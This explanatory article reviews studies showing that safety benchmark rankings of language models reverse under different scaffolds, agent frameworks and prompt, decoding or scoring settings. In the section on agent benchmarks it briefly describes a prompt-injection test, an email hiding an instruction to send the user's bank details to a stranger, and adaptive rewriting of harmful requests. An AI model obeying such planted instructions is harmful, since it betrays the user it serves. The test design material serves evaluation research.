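# Why Safety Benchmark Rankings Flip Under Small Changes to Scaffolding

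## What is a safety ranking, and what does a scaffold change?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that measures how often a language model responds safely, for example by refusing to help with a crime or by answering a question about an old man and a young one without relying on a stereotype. A safety ranking lists several models in order of their scores on the same benchmark. Other software often sits between the questions and the model, and it can change the order.

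A recent example comes from capability testing, not safety testing. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that places a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes its two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter setup uses features built by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% on the Standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

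Fable's score with an adapter is a little less certain. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable at 97.72% and Astra at 100% but doesn't name the setup. It also lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, which matches the adapter score Faisal gives for that model, so the whole column probably shows adapter scores. If so, Fable trails Astra by about 2 points with an adapter and leads it by about 11 in the other setup.

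Both setups are reasonable. ARC Prize reports both because one shows how models compare through a shared interface and the other shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that product developers tune the software around a model to that model's quirks, while ARC deliberately keeps its own software generic.

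A scaffold is the software around a model that decides what text the model sees, how many times to call it and how to combine its outputs. ARC Prize calls this a "harness", which can be confusing because evaluators also use the term "harness settings" for a set of smaller choices: the prompt template, the decoding (how the model picks each next word), any worked examples in the prompt, the scoring rule and the numerical precision. A configuration is one complete combination of scaffold and harness settings. The effect of a setting can depend on the scaffold. When ARC Prize varied how much reasoning the earlier GPT-6 Astra could do, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup but never fell below 96.7% with the adapter.

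A rank reversal occurs when model A scores above model B in one configuration and below it in another.

### From one question to a rank

Each question or prompt in a benchmark is called an item. The evaluator wraps the item in a prompt, usually by adding instructions such as "answer with a single letter", and sends it to the model. A scorer, which may be a few lines of code or a second language model, then marks the model's response 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe.

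Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They write *x<sub>mj</sub>* for the score of model *m* on item *j*, and set it to 1 when the response is the one the benchmark rewards. The safety score of model *m* on a benchmark of *n* items is then the plain average:

*S<sub>m</sub>* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x<sub>mj</sub>*

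Sorting the models by *S* gives the ranking. On a benchmark of 500 items, one percentage point is five items, so adjacent models may differ by only a handful of items. The average also doesn't show which items a model failed. Two models that both score 90% may have failed entirely different ones.

Some responses fit neither label, so researchers have to decide how to handle them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, once directly and once through each of three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored responses. It excluded 625 empty responses, most of which had hit the output length limit, but counted multiple-choice responses as wrong when the scorer could not extract an answer. A zero in the data can therefore mean either a biased answer or an answer in a form the scorer did not recognise.

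### Formats and scorers

Many safety benchmarks are multiple-choice. The model picks from a list of options, and the scorer extracts the chosen letter and compares it with an answer key. This method, called answer extraction, takes little compute and always gives the same response the same score. Gringras scored about four fifths of the responses this way.

An open-ended item has no answer options, so the model writes its own response. This is closer to how people use these systems but much harder to score. The usual solution is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the response and labels it. Gringras used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and had Claude Opus 4.6 re-score a sample of 3,975 rows as a check. Earlier research that Gringras reviews found that strong judges agree with human raters more than 80% of the time, but tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular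 position, and their own output. The preference for their own output is a concern when the ranking includes models related to the judge.

Cruder scorers are still used. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, comes with a string match that checks for set phrases, regardless of what the response means. A string match can count a response as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even if it then gives the harmful instructions.

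The same benchmark can be run in different formats. Gringras ran TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test with an exact-match key. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had models write out their answers and scored them with BLEURT-20, a trained metric of how closely one text matches another in meaning. Both results are called "TruthfulQA scores", but there is no particular reason to expect the same ranking of models from both.

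### What the benchmarks ask

**BBQ**, the Bias Benchmark for QA, pairs a short passage about people from different social groups with a question that could be answered using a stereotype. In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the safe choice is that the answer can't be determined. In the disambiguated version, the passage supports a specific answer, which is correct whether or not it fits the stereotype. The items cover nine dimensions of bias, including age and gender.

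**TruthfulQA** asks questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. The true answer counts as safe, though truthfulness may not be a safety property. Gringras included the benchmark as a control and expected scaffolds to make no difference, because a plain factual question creates no conflict between helpfulness and safety.

**XSTest** tests for exaggerated caution. It mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, with prompts that are unsafe. A model does well by answering the harmless prompts and refusing the unsafe ones.

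**OR-Bench** measures over-refusal. Its hard subset consists of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and a model earns the point by answering helpfully. Gringras combined 250 of these prompts with 250 from XSTest into one 500-item test, in which a model should answer 375 prompts and refuse 125.

**HarmBench** consists of requests for help with harmful acts, such as writing malware. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use 296 of its items and score the responses with an LLM judge. A model generally earns the point by refusing.

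**The Anthropic sycophancy items** come from a collection of tests that language models wrote for Anthropic. In each item, a user expresses a strong opinion and then asks the model a multiple-choice question on the same subject. The safe answer is the one that goes against the user's view, so a model that would have agreed with the user anyway is still marked wrong. Gringras first registered a different set from the same collection, with questions such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism, and realised only later that these tested factual recall about AI, not sycophancy.

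"Safe" means different things on different tests. A model that refused every request would score 100% on HarmBench if the judge made no errors. The same model would score 25% on Gringras's merged XSTest and OR-Bench set, where a model that refused nothing would score 75%.

### Four ways to run the same model

Most published safety evaluations use a **direct call**. The model receives the benchmark's instructions as its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) and the item as the user's message. It responds once, and the scorer grades that response.

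**ReAct**, short for reasoning and acting, is a loop in which the model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, reads the result, and repeats until it has an answer. Gringras allowed up to five rounds and supplied three simple tools: a calculator, a text search over the prompt itself, and a scratchpad. The scaffold called the model again only if the model had used a tool, which happened in 3,517 of the 14,441 runs whose rounds were recorded. In the other three quarters, ReAct consisted of a single call with longer instructions.

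In a **multi-agent critic** scaffold, the model answers, a second copy of the model with different instructions looks for problems in the answer, and the first copy may then revise it once. Gringras expected this review to make models more likely to refuse harmless prompts.

In **map-reduce**, one call breaks the question into sub-questions, separate worker calls answer them, and a final call, the reducer, merges the answers. Gringras describes this as a common pattern in enterprise systems.

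An invented item in the style of BBQ shows the differences. The passage reads, "Two nurses, one aged 24 and one aged 61, started on the ward's new records system on Monday." The question is, "Who kept asking for help with it?" The options are (A) the 24-year-old, (B) the 61-year-old and (C) cannot be determined. The passage doesn't indicate who did, so C is the safe answer. The table follows the structure of Gringras's four configurations, but the wording, the choice of tool and the number of workers are illustrative.

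| Scaffold | Call | Instructions the model receives | Text the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | Benchmark instructions | Passage, question, options A to C |
| ReAct | 1 | Benchmark instructions, plus the rules of the loop and the tools | Passage, question, options A to C |
| ReAct | 2 (only after a tool call) | As in call 1 | All of the above, its own first thought, and the result of a search for the word "help" |
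| Critic | 1 | Benchmark instructions | Passage, question, options A to C |
| Critic | 2 | Critic's instructions only: look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content | The item and the first answer |
| Critic | 3 (if it revises) | Benchmark instructions | The item, the first answer and the critique |
| Map-reduce | 1 (split) | Splitting instructions only | Passage, question, options A to C |
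| Map-reduce | 2 (worker) | Benchmark instructions, plus the worker's | "Two nurses aged 24 and 61 started on a new records system on Monday. What do we know about how each of them managed?" |
| Map-reduce | 3 (worker) | As in call 2 | "Which nurse, the 24-year-old or the 61-year-old, kept asking for help with the new system?" |
| Map-reduce | 4 (merge) | Benchmark instructions, plus the reducer's | Passage, question, options A to C, and both workers' answers |

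In every scaffold, the call that produces the final answer includes the full item, so the same extraction rule works throughout. The scaffolds differ in the material accumulated before that call. In the last row, the reducer's input may include a guess about the older nurse from a worker that was never given option C.

Gringras held the model version, the item content and the temperature constant across the four. The temperature was 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible (GPT-5.2 does not allow this setting). But every scaffold has internal prompts, such as the critic's list of things to look for, and the design cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the prompts' wording. A different team's critic might behave differently. The scaffolds are also plain default versions, without the document retrieval and larger toolsets of commercial products.

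A benchmark and a scaffold can also interfere with each other, because their instructions often share one system prompt. Gringras tried another framework, the Recursive Language Model, with GPT-5.2, and in all ten cases a restrictive benchmark instruction stopped the scaffold from working.

### Who relies on the order

Developers publish safety scores in model cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Gringras notes that the scores for bias, truthfulness and similar properties come from direct calls to the model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that benchmark results drive leaderboards, release decisions and marketing.

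In most of these uses, the order matters more than the number. A score of 90% on BBQ means little without other models' scores to compare it with. A leaderboard exists to show who is ahead. A developer that advertises "the safest model" is claiming first place, so one reversal at the top makes the claim false. Release decisions often involve a ranking of two models, because the developer wants to know whether the new version is safer than the one it replaces.

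Ranking flips can also affect regulators, even though a rule would more naturally set a pass mark than require a certain rank. If the mark falls between two models' scores, one model passes and the other fails. A change of scaffold that moves both scores across the mark in opposite directions would then lead the regulator to approve the model it would otherwise have blocked.

The problem is most practical for buyers. A company choosing a model for its customer service desk may well take the one with the best safety scores. It then runs that model inside its own scaffold, perhaps one that splits each complaint into sub-tasks. The published ranking came from calling the models directly, so it may not hold inside that scaffold.

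## How much do scaffolds reorder leading models?

Gringras's study shows how much the ranking of models changes inside a scaffold. It tested six models as they stood in February 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. The figures below come from the October 2026 revision, which corrected several results in an earlier version.

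Six models were meant to answer the same 2,617 items in all four configurations, for a total of 62,808 responses. Gringras dropped 2,696 responses. Most of these were 2,000 sycophancy responses labelled Gemini 3 Pro that came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro therefore has no score on sycophancy, the benchmark where the other models did worst, so its overall average looks better than it should. The rankings below compare only the other five models.

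Gringras pre-registered the study, putting the hypotheses and analysis plan on public record before the data came in. This stops a researcher from trying many analyses and reporting only the most striking one. After the original registration, Gringras added Mistral and the sycophancy items and changed the main statistical model. A configuration error also halved the output limit for scaffolded calls. Gringras discloses these departures from the plan, and none looks designed to produce a reversal.

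### The average effect of each scaffold

Across all six models and four benchmarks, direct calls gave a safe response 75.9% of the time. ReAct and the multi-agent critic each lowered that rate by 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe response in every 14.

A study can find no significant effect from a scaffold simply because it is too small to detect one, so Gringras tested for equivalence. The test used a margin of 2 points, set in advance as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. A scaffold counts as equivalent to a direct call only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lies within that margin. ReAct passes, with an interval of 0.3 to 1.2 points lost, and so does the critic, with 0.3 to 1.4. Map-reduce falls far short of passing.

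Two of the three scaffolds appear harmless overall, but only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark pass the same test. The critic lowered BBQ scores by 7.6 points and raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1. Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.4 points, partly because its workers rarely see the answer options, but raised scores on the merged XSTest and OR-Bench set by 6.7.

Gains and losses also cancel within a single model. Under the critic, DeepSeek lost 9.6 points on BBQ and gained 9.7 on TruthfulQA, but its overall score rose by only 0.6 points.

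Gringras also tested whether each scaffold affects all models alike, and found clear evidence that scaffolds affect some models more than others. The test compared the fit of two statistical models. In the first, a scaffold shifts every language model's odds of a safe response by the same factor. The second adds 15 terms that let the shift differ between language models. If scaffolds affected all language models equally, the test statistic would be around 15. It was 493.2, and the probability of a value that high by chance is below 10<sup>−94</sup>.

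That alone doesn't prove that any two models change places. Suppose model A leads model B by *g* points in direct calls, and a scaffold changes their scores by *d<sub>A</sub>* and *d<sub>B</sub>*. The lead inside the scaffold is then

*g* + *d<sub>A</sub>* − *d<sub>B</sub>*

and the order reverses when *d<sub>B</sub>* − *d<sub>A</sub>* is larger than *g*. The average effect of the scaffold appears nowhere in this expression. If map-reduce had cost every model exactly 7.3 points, the ranking would have stayed the same. A scaffold with an average effect of zero can still reorder the whole list, if some models gain what others lose.

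### Rankings on all four benchmarks

Gringras publishes each model's direct score and its change under each scaffold. Adding the two gives the four rankings below.

| Place | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opus 4.6, 85.2% | Opus 4.6, 83.2% | Opus 4.6, 83.9% | Opus 4.6, 69.7% |
| 2 | GPT-5.2, 73.4% | GPT-5.2, 72.6% | DeepSeek, 70.8% (tie) | Llama 4, 67.9% |
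| 3 | Mistral, 72.9% | DeepSeek, 71.2% | Llama 4, 70.8% (tie) | Mistral, 66.8% |
| 4 | DeepSeek, 70.2% | Mistral, 70.1% | GPT-5.2, 69.5% | GPT-5.2, 66.5% |
| 5 | Llama 4, 67.0% | Llama 4, 69.4% | Mistral, 69.0% | DeepSeek, 55.1% |
| Pairs that swap, out of 10 | – | 1 | 4, and 1 tie | 4 |

The critic scaffold moves GPT-5.2 from second to fourth and Llama 4 from last to a tie for second. It reorders four pairs of models, while ReAct, which has the same average effect, reorders one. Map-reduce also reorders four pairs, but its average effect is about nine times as large as the critic's.

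A gap of less than about 2.5 points between two models in the table could easily be noise. Each score rests on roughly 2,500 to 2,600 responses. The standard error of a score *p* from *n* responses is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 0.9 points for scores near 70%. A gap between two models carries the error of both scores, so its standard error is about 1.3 points.

In direct calls, GPT-5.2 led Llama 4 by 6.4 points, or about five standard errors. Under the critic, it trailed by 1.3 points, or about one standard error, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points behind to 1.2 points ahead. The 7.7-point swing between the two configurations has a standard error of 1.8, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The data therefore show that GPT-5.2 lost its lead, but not that Llama 4 overtook it.

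This calculation treats all responses as independent. The models answered the same items, and an item that is hard for one tends to be hard for the others, so the true error in the gaps is probably a little smaller. It would have to be much smaller for the reversals in the critic column to be reliable. GPT-5.2, Mistral, DeepSeek and Llama 4 span 6.4 points in direct calls but only 1.8 points under the critic, which is too close for their order to mean much.

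GPT-5.2's fall comes almost entirely from BBQ, which supplies 800 of the 2,617 items. The model lost 11.9 points on BBQ, which accounts for about 3.6 of the 3.9 points it lost overall. Across the six models, the critic lowered accuracy on the disambiguated BBQ items, where the passage contains the answer, from 84.9% to 67.9%. Accuracy on the ambiguous items rose slightly, so the critic did not make the models pick more stereotyped answers to those questions.

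A second experiment by Gringras supports the idea that this kind of review hurts GPT-5.2 more than Llama 4. Gringras ran 300 BBQ items through chains of four calls, with instructions ranging from neutral to an aggressive search for bias. Without the chain, GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% and Llama 4 scored 92.0%. With the aggressive instructions, GPT-5.2 fell to 79.7% and Llama 4 to 87.7%. The 8-point gap is nearly three standard errors, which is stronger evidence that Llama 4 leads than anything in the main ranking, but it applies to only one benchmark and an unusually forceful prompt. The items also appear in the main study, so the two results aren't fully independent.

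The best-supported swap in the overall scores is between DeepSeek and Llama 4. DeepSeek led by 3.2 points in direct calls but trailed by 12.8 under map-reduce. The 12.8-point gap is far larger than chance would explain. The 3.2-point lead is about 2.5 standard errors, which would be good evidence if this pair had been chosen in advance but is weaker because it was picked out of ten.

Opus 4.6 stays first in every column, but its lead over the runner-up falls from 11.8 points in direct calls to 1.8 under map-reduce, which is too little to separate it from Llama 4. A developer's claim that Opus is the safest of these five models would have very little support under map-reduce, though strong support in the other three configurations.

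### Sycophancy

The overall scores combine four benchmarks of different sizes, so two models can swap ranks because of how the benchmarks are combined. The sycophancy items avoid this problem because they form a single test of 500 questions, and the five models start with widely different scores on it. The table gives the share of responses that went against the user's stated view.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent critic | Map-reduce |
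|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% |

ReAct and the critic leave the order unchanged. DeepSeek comes within 0.2 points of GPT-5.2 under ReAct but does not pass it.

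Map-reduce reverses the order of three of the ten model pairs. GPT-5.2 and Mistral both pass Opus 4.6, and Mistral also passes DeepSeek. Opus loses 16.8 points and drops from first to third, while Llama 4 gains 18.8 points and nearly triples its score. The average for all five models rises by 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the average alone doesn't show that the top model has changed.

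With about 500 items per score, a gap between two models has a standard error of about 3 points. By that measure the three swaps are not equally convincing:

- **GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6.** Opus led by 6.5 points in direct calls, about two standard errors, and trailed by 13.6 under map-reduce, more than four. This is the only one of the three with reasonable evidence on both sides.
- **Mistral and Opus 4.6.** Opus led by 16.8 points and then trailed by 1.2. It clearly lost its lead, but the two may simply be level.
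- **Mistral and DeepSeek.** The gap was 2.4 points one way and then 3.0 points the other. Both are within noise.

Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 leads clearly and the other four models finish within 3.6 points of each other, so those four are best described as tied. In direct calls, the same four spanned 38 points. A buyer choosing between Opus and Llama 4 for resistance to sycophancy would see a very large difference in the published scores but almost none under map-reduce.

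### A tested model helped to build the test

Gringras built the evaluation pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which then came first of the five models in every overall ranking. In a post about the earlier version of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras says that small decisions during development may have favoured the kind of responses Opus gives. The layout of options in a prompt, or the rule for extracting an answer, could unintentionally suit one model better than another.

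As safeguards, Gringras ran all models through the same code, with no special handling of prompts or scores, and did most of the scoring by mechanical comparison with an answer key. Gringras also repeated the main tests without Opus. The average loss under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic were no longer statistically significant. The evidence that scaffolds affect models differently remained very strong.

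The conflict matters most for Opus's first-place ranking. It matters little for GPT-5.2's lost lead over Llama 4, because neither model helped build the pipeline to a comparable degree, though Gringras did use GPT and Gemini at some stages. A general advantage for Opus wouldn't explain why it lost more than any other model under map-reduce, but the pipeline might suit Opus in direct calls and not in map-reduce, which would produce this pattern. The only real remedy is for another team to rebuild the pipeline with a different model, as Gringras recommends.

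The corrections between versions are another reason for caution. The post reports that the critic reduced over-refusal, but in the October revision over-refusal is slightly higher with the critic than in direct calls (32.0% against 30.9%), and the difference isn't significant.

### Commercial agent frameworks

Gringras wrote the main study's scaffolds from scratch. Developers more often start from an existing framework, so Gringras also tested LangChain, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. These tests used only 50 items per configuration. At that size, a score near 85% has a standard error of about 5 points, so only large differences are meaningful.

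Two scaffolds with the same name can have very different effects. On the same 50 BBQ items, Gringras's version of map-reduce lowered DeepSeek's score by 28 points, while LangChain's lowered it by 4, which could be noise. LangChain's version shows each worker the original question as well as its own part of it, which Gringras's doesn't. The map-reduce rankings above may therefore not carry over to a company that builds on LangChain.

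Other results from these tests:

- A LangChain sequence that repeatedly told the model to check for bias cost 24 points on BBQ.
- Handing the question from one agent to another in OpenAI's SDK cost 6 points, again within noise.
- In CrewAI, a team of three agents answered 48 of 50 items correctly and a team of two answered 42. On a larger sample of 150 items the difference was 8 points.

The map-reduce and CrewAI comparisons used only DeepSeek, so they can't show whether models change rank. They do show how easily a bug can be mistaken for a scaffold effect. CrewAI at first appeared to beat OpenAI's SDK by 48 points on a test of factual recall, but the scoring code was counting the word "I", as in "I can determine that", as the answer to a multiple-choice question. Responses in the OpenAI framework tended to be long sentences and those in CrewAI single letters, so the error affected only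 the OpenAI scores. After Gringras fixed it, the gap fell to 15 points.

### Agents that act

All of this evidence comes from models answering questions. A newer kind of benchmark gives the model tools, such as an email account and a file system, and scores what it does with them. One task might ask the agent to summarise an email that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's bank details to a stranger. Such a task can't be run as a direct call, because the model can't read the email without a scaffold, so these benchmarks always rank models inside a particular scaffold.

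Many of these studies can't show whether the scaffold changes the ranking, because they run most of their models in only one framework. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested five models in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, but tested only Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two others. *Claw-Eval* (2026) deliberately uses a single scaffold. It argues that commercial products such as Claude Code differ in their tools and change with every release, so a score obtained in one partly measures the product and soon becomes impossible to reproduce. That is a good reason to fix the scaffold when comparing models, but the resulting ranking may not hold for people who use the products.

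In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight open-weight models (models anyone can download) in three frameworks, OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw, with the same tasks and judge. The average scores were almost identical, at 51.8, 50.4 and 52.3 out of 100, but individual models moved by as much as 15 points between frameworks, some up and some down. This is the pattern Gringras found for sycophancy, now with real tools and different models.

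A 15-point change is large compared with the gaps between models in the study's main results, which come from OpenClaw. The eight models' scores range from 64.7 for GLM-5 to 37.9 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and neighbours are about 4 points apart on average. MiniMax-M2.5 is fourth with 53.6. If the other scores stayed the same, gaining 15 points would move it to first and losing 15 would move it to seventh.

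Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of all twelve models with a score of 83.9, which was 14.2 points ahead of the next model. That lead is nearly as large as the biggest shift among the open-weight models, so Opus might well stay first under a different framework. But the framework comparison did not include Opus, and Opus was also the judge that scored every model's behaviour, including its own.

The choice of attack can change the ranking as much as the choice of framework. Li and colleagues tested openly harmful user requests in two versions, one with fixed prompts and one in which another model kept rewriting each prompt in response to the agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from sixth of twelve with fixed prompts to first with rewritten ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from second to ninth. The rewriting meant that the models no longer faced identical prompts. The published rates also imply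 only 46 tasks in each version, so differences of a few points are weak evidence, but DeepSeek's drop from 74.0 to 47.7 is too large to dismiss.

Two further studies compare OpenClaw with scaffolds that developers build for their own models, and they disagree about how much the choice of scaffold matters. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found that one such scaffold improved safety relative to OpenClaw, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reduced it because GPT-5.4 carried out many more actions there. Moving each model from OpenClaw to its own developer's scaffold therefore shifts their safety in opposite directions, which changes the gap between them. *ClawsBench* (2026), which uses simulated office software, found much smaller differences. With all the benchmark's added instructions switched on, the rates of unsafe actions in Claude Code and Codex were within 3 points of the rate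 in OpenClaw.

Instructions had larger effects in ClawsBench. Adding "skills", packaged guidance on how to use the tools, raised the rate of unsafe actions. Adding a general prompt as well lowered the rate again, by 21.9 points for Claude Sonnet in Claude Code and 27.5 points for Gemini Flash-Lite in Google's command-line agent. So two companies could use the same model and framework and still get quite different safety results, depending on the instructions they added.

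The most careful check of whether an agent ranking can be reproduced comes from the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. They agreed on 12 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting with another company without leaking internal notes to it, and each then built its own ReAct scaffold and tool environment. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) reports the results for three unnamed models, A, B and C, with ten runs of each task in each pipeline. Both institutes used the same judge model and broadly the same yes-or-no criteria.

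On the six tasks that Singapore designed, models A and C changed places:

| Model | Safety criteria met, Singapore's pipeline | Safety criteria met, Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| A | 242 of 284 (85.2%) | 222 of 253 (87.7%) |
| B | 290 of 290 (100%) | 273 of 274 (99.6%) |
| C | 246 of 283 (86.9%) | 224 of 272 (82.4%) |

The published table lists A's first score as 80.0%, but the counts give 85.2%. Both gaps between A and C could be due to chance, especially since several criteria come from the same run and tend to pass or fail together.

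Model A also may not have behaved more safely than C in Korea's pipeline. It may have moved ahead partly because it reached fewer of the steps where it could have gone wrong. The institutes excluded any criterion the agent didn't get far enough to be tested on. If an agent never sends an email, for example, no one can say whether the email would have leaked anything. For model A, they excluded 6 of 290 criteria in Singapore's pipeline and 37 in Korea's. For C, the number rose only from 7 to 18.

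On the six tasks Korea designed, the order was B, A, C in both pipelines. Model B had the highest safety score on both sets of tasks whichever institute ran them, leading by 6 to 13 points.

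## Can prompt, decoding and scoring settings alone flip a ranking?

Rankings can flip even without a scaffold. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) gave three small open-weight models the same questions and varied only the harness settings. On each of five benchmarks, at least one pair of models changed places.

The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The five benchmarks were TruthfulQA, BBQ, XSTest, ToxiGen and CrowS-Pairs. ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful statements about minority groups, including ones without obvious slurs. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ mainly in whether they express a stereotype.

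The study varied four settings:

- The prompt was a bare question, a question with an instruction to be careful and honest, a detailed multiple-choice instruction, or a request to think step by step.
- The model either always picked the likeliest next word (greedy decoding) or sampled at random, at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7. Higher temperatures make unlikely words more common. Each sampled score is an average of five runs.
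- The prompt contained zero, three or five worked examples.
- Scoring was either free-form or by log-probability. In free-form scoring, the model writes a response and a program extracts the answer. In log-probability scoring, the model writes nothing. The evaluator calculates how probable the model finds each listed answer and takes the most probable one.

Free-form scoring allows 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. Log-probability scoring allows only 12, because decoding settings have no effect when the model generates no text. That gives 48 configurations per benchmark, except for CrowS-Pairs, which works only with log-probabilities and so has 12. With three models, there are 612 scores in total.

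### The flip rate

To measure how often a pair of models changes places, Li, Fan and Zhuang count the configurations in which model A scores higher (*N<sub>A</sub>*) and those in which model B does (*N<sub>B</sub>*). The flip rate is the smaller count divided by the total number of configurations, *N*:

flip rate = min(*N<sub>A</sub>*, *N<sub>B</sub>*) / *N*

If A wins in 36 of 48 configurations and B wins in 12, the flip rate is 12/48 = 0.25. An evaluator who picked a configuration at random would have a one in four chance of ranking B first. The rate can't exceed 0.5, because the smaller of two counts can't be more than half the total.

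A rate of zero means that neither model ever overtakes the other, though they may sometimes tie. Any rate above zero shows that a reversal exists, but doesn't measure its size. If B wins in only one configuration, the flip rate is 1/48, or about 0.02, whether B wins by 1 item out of 295 or by 100.

The table gives the highest flip rate among the three pairs of models. The number in brackets is how many of the six possible orderings of the three models appeared.

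| Benchmark | All settings | Free-form only | Log-probability only | Mainstream settings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 (5) | 0.361 (4) | 0 (1) | 0.407 (4) |
| BBQ | 0.438 (4) | 0.250 (3) | 0.083 (2) | 0.407 (3) |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 (5) | 0.361 (5) | 0.417 (3) | 0.444 (4) |
| XSTest | 0.292 (6) | 0.361 (6) | 0.167 (3) | 0.333 (5) |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 (3) | – | 0.250 (3) | 0 (2) |

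The two middle columns address the objection that rankings flip because free-form and log-probability scoring measure different things. Free-form scoring evaluates what the model writes, while log-probability scoring evaluates which listed answer the model assigns the highest probability, so some disagreement is expected. This difference explains part of the result on TruthfulQA, where all 12 log-probability configurations give the same order and the flip rate falls from 0.479 with both methods to 0.361 with free-form scoring alone. But 0.361 is still high, and on ToxiGen and XSTest the rate is slightly higher with free-form scoring alone than with both methods.

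The last column excludes the step-by-step prompt and the temperature of 0.7, which are not standard for these benchmarks. Li, Fan and Zhuang call the remaining settings the core, although one of them, a temperature of 0.3, was their own choice and is not a default in the common evaluation packages. With only the core settings, CrowS-Pairs has no reversals, but the other four benchmarks still do, and the flip rate on ToxiGen rises. A flip rate therefore depends on which configurations the researcher counts, and nobody knows how often real evaluators use each one.

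### All six orders on XSTest

On XSTest, an evaluator could put the three models in any order by choosing the settings. Five of the six orders are still possible with mainstream settings, but the sixth requires a temperature of 0.7.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. XSTest normally checks whether a model answers or refuses a prompt, but log-probability scoring needs a fixed list of answers, so the study must have turned at least part of the test into a choice between labels. All three models also have the same lowest score, 50.5%, on both XSTest and ToxiGen. This is probably because a model gave every item the same label in some configurations, and a score produced that way doesn't measure safety.

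Li, Fan and Zhuang checked for responses their program could not read. When they removed every configuration in which it failed on more than 5% of any model's responses, all six orders still appeared. That check would not catch a model that gave the same readable answer every time.

### Real reversals and near-ties

Two equally safe models could also have a flip rate close to 0.5, because small random differences would determine which ranks higher each time. The flip rate alone can't distinguish this case from one where a setting reverses a large difference in scores.

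On BBQ, the models may well be nearly equal. Averaged over the 48 configurations, Qwen scores 69.4%, Yi 68.1% and Mistral 66.1%. The standard error of a gap between two models on about 295 items is roughly 3 to 4 points, if their errors are independent. Scores in individual configurations vary far more than these averages, with Qwen's ranging from 33.1% to 86.0%, but the flip rate doesn't measure how far apart the models are in each configuration.

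TruthfulQA provides better evidence. Li, Fan and Zhuang publish the order of the models in four simple configurations, all with greedy decoding and no worked examples:

| Prompt | Scoring | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Free-form | Yi | Mistral | Qwen |
| Bare question | Log-probability | Mistral | Qwen | Yi |
| Detailed | Free-form | Qwen | Yi | Mistral |
| Detailed | Log-probability | Mistral | Qwen | Yi |

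In the first row, each model leads the next by at least 15 points, well beyond chance. Changing only the scoring method moves Yi from first to last, and changing only the prompt moves Qwen from last to first, barely ahead of Yi. In the other three rows, neighbouring models are mostly 2 to 8 points apart. Yi's large lead in the first row therefore certainly disappears, but the evidence that Yi then falls behind is weaker.

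These orders stayed the same, except for one exact tie between Qwen and Yi, when the researchers repeated the scoring on three random subsets, each with 80% of the items. But the subsets overlap heavily, all drawn from the same 295 items. A fresh sample of questions would be a much harder test, and the study has only one sample per benchmark.

Kendall's tau measures how closely the ranking in one configuration matches the ranking in another. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite and 0 on average when they are unrelated. Its average over all pairs of configurations is 0.05 on TruthfulQA, between 0.13 and 0.16 on BBQ, ToxiGen and XSTest, and 0.63 on CrowS-Pairs. These averages are imprecise because there are only three models, but on every benchmark except CrowS-Pairs, the ranking in one configuration barely predicts the ranking in another.

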